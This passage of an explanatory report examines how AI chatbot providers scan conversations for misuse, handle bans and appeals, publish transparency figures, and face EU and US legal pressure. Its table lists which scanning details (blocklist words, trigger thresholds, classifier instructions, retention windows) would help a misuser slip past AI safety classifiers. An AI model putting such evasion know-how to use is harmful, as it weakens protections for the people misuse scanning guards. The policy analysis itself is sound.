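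For comparison, the European Commission says that online platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them under the EU's Digital Services Act. Many of those decisions concerned individual posts, which limits the comparison with chatbot accounts. A low reversal rate can mean that a company's first decisions were usually right or that it rarely takes appeals seriously.

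A technical fault can lock users out even when no one has misjudged a conversation. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts because of a fault and restored access the same day, according to IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), which copies OpenAI's status log. On the company's forum, rvarella complained in *Account Deactivated* that OpenAI was denying appeals without explanation after a bug had closed accounts. A reply confirmed that a known issue had wrongly closed some accounts and told anyone still locked out to open a support ticket. It isn't clear whether this was the same fault. Appeals staff should check for a technical error before they look for a broken rule, and affected users shouldn't have to learn about the error from a forum.

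### What the transparency reports count

OpenAI's main transparency page focuses on governments and child safety. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 government requests for account details, 146 for the content of conversations and 28 emergency requests. All three figures had roughly doubled or tripled in six months. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* for the second half of 2025 reports that the company disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content, but only one of ten emergency requests.

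OpenAI's transparency page includes the 28 emergency requests from agencies but not the company's own referrals, which it counted in a separate announcement in October. The page also has no totals for bans or appeals.

Some of that information is in OpenAI's European reports, which put the figures on complaints in separate spreadsheets. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company lists warnings under suspensions and that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, so the number of suspensions is not the number of people locked out.

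Anthropic's main page covers bans and appeals, which OpenAI's does not, and it splits child safety reports by how the company found the material. Of 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new images. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. Anthropic doesn't explain why these categories add up to 254 fewer than the total. Separating hash matches from classifier detections is useful because a classifier is more likely to mistake a medical photograph for abuse. The page doesn't include a count of voluntary police referrals for violence.

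Google has published company-wide counts of government requests and child safety reports for years. These counts include services such as Gmail and YouTube, so a Gemini user can't learn much from them about chatbot conversations.

Christakis's *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Part 2 (June 2026) concludes that the criteria, volumes and error rates of police referrals are almost entirely hidden from the public. This slightly overstated OpenAI's secrecy, since the company had published its criteria in April. OpenAI has since released a count of referrals, but the error rates are still unpublished.

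OpenAI and Anthropic also don't say on their main transparency pages how many conversations their software flags, how many of the flagged conversations human reviewers read, or how many the reviewers dismiss. These are the best figures for judging how far scanning intrudes on innocent users. The Digital Services Act requires the services it covers to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation, but Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) applies to only some features of Claude.ai.

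### What would help a poisoner

The main argument against telling users how scanning works is that people who misuse AI also read help pages. The argument is sound for some details and weak for others.

| Detail | What a misuser could do with it |
|---|---|
| Words on a blocklist | Avoid them |
| The number of suspicious requests that triggers a closer look | Stop one short |
| The exact instructions given to a classifier | Test disguises against a copy at home |
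| How long the provider keeps text | Spread an attack over a longer period |
| The test for a police referral | Leave out a target or a date |
| The kinds of harm the software looks for | Very little, since the usage policy already lists them |
| Whether people read flagged chats | Decide to go elsewhere, as any other user might |
| Error rates and appeal results | Almost nothing |

Providers should keep the first three secret. The next two could help an attacker a little, but users have a strong interest in knowing them, and the companies have already published several of these details. Anthropic tells customers about its 30-day window for detecting attacks, and OpenAI has explained that a referral doesn't require a target, means and timing. Neither company could now argue convincingly that users must not know such things. The last three are safe to publish.

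Telling individual users that someone has read their conversation is harder. Christakis recommends telling them where feasible, or at least giving them a log that shows the kinds of access. But if the poisoner learns that a reviewer read his question and took no action, he knows his cover story worked.

A provider could reduce this risk by waiting six months to send a notice and not identifying the conversation: "In the past year, a member of our safety team read one of your chats and took no action." It would send nothing while a police case was open. In the earlier example with two automated checks, reviewers read about 50 harmless conversations in every million, so about one in 20 people who had 1,000 conversations a year would get such a notice each year. Some would find it upsetting, but they would know that someone had read their chat, and the provider would have a reason to keep the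 number of notices down.

### Legal pressure

European data protection law already requires much of the checklist. A company must tell people why it uses their data, who receives it, and how long it keeps the data or how it decides when to delete it. It doesn't have to publish its classifier thresholds. Someone banned by software alone can also ask for a person to reconsider if the ban affects them seriously enough, though a court might not think losing a chatbot account qualifies.

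A warning can't replace these duties. Christakis points to a 2024 report on ChatGPT in which European regulators say that companies may not shift responsibility for data protection onto users by making them answerable for what they type. Google's advice to keep secrets out of Gemini is honest, but Google must still protect any that people enter.

OpenAI will soon face more obligations under the Digital Services Act. In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including risks to fundamental rights such as privacy, so the assessment could reasonably cover misuse scanning. The company has until January 2027 to comply,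 according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. On 14 October 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, as Axios first reported (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Each is more than 50 pages long, with questions about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's description of the Axios story (*FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

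The inquiry is about safety incidents, and the FTC may never look at misuse scanning. But its lawyers could compare the marketing with the privacy policies to check whether a company advertised more privacy than it provided. King and colleagues note that, as a remedy, the agency has made three companies delete both personal data and the algorithms they had built with it, although none was a large chatbot developer.

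American law can also discourage candour. A company that promises to delete flagged chats after two years can face legal action if it keeps one longer. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to keep chats "as long as necessary". A rule requiring every provider to answer the same five questions would remove the advantage of being vague.
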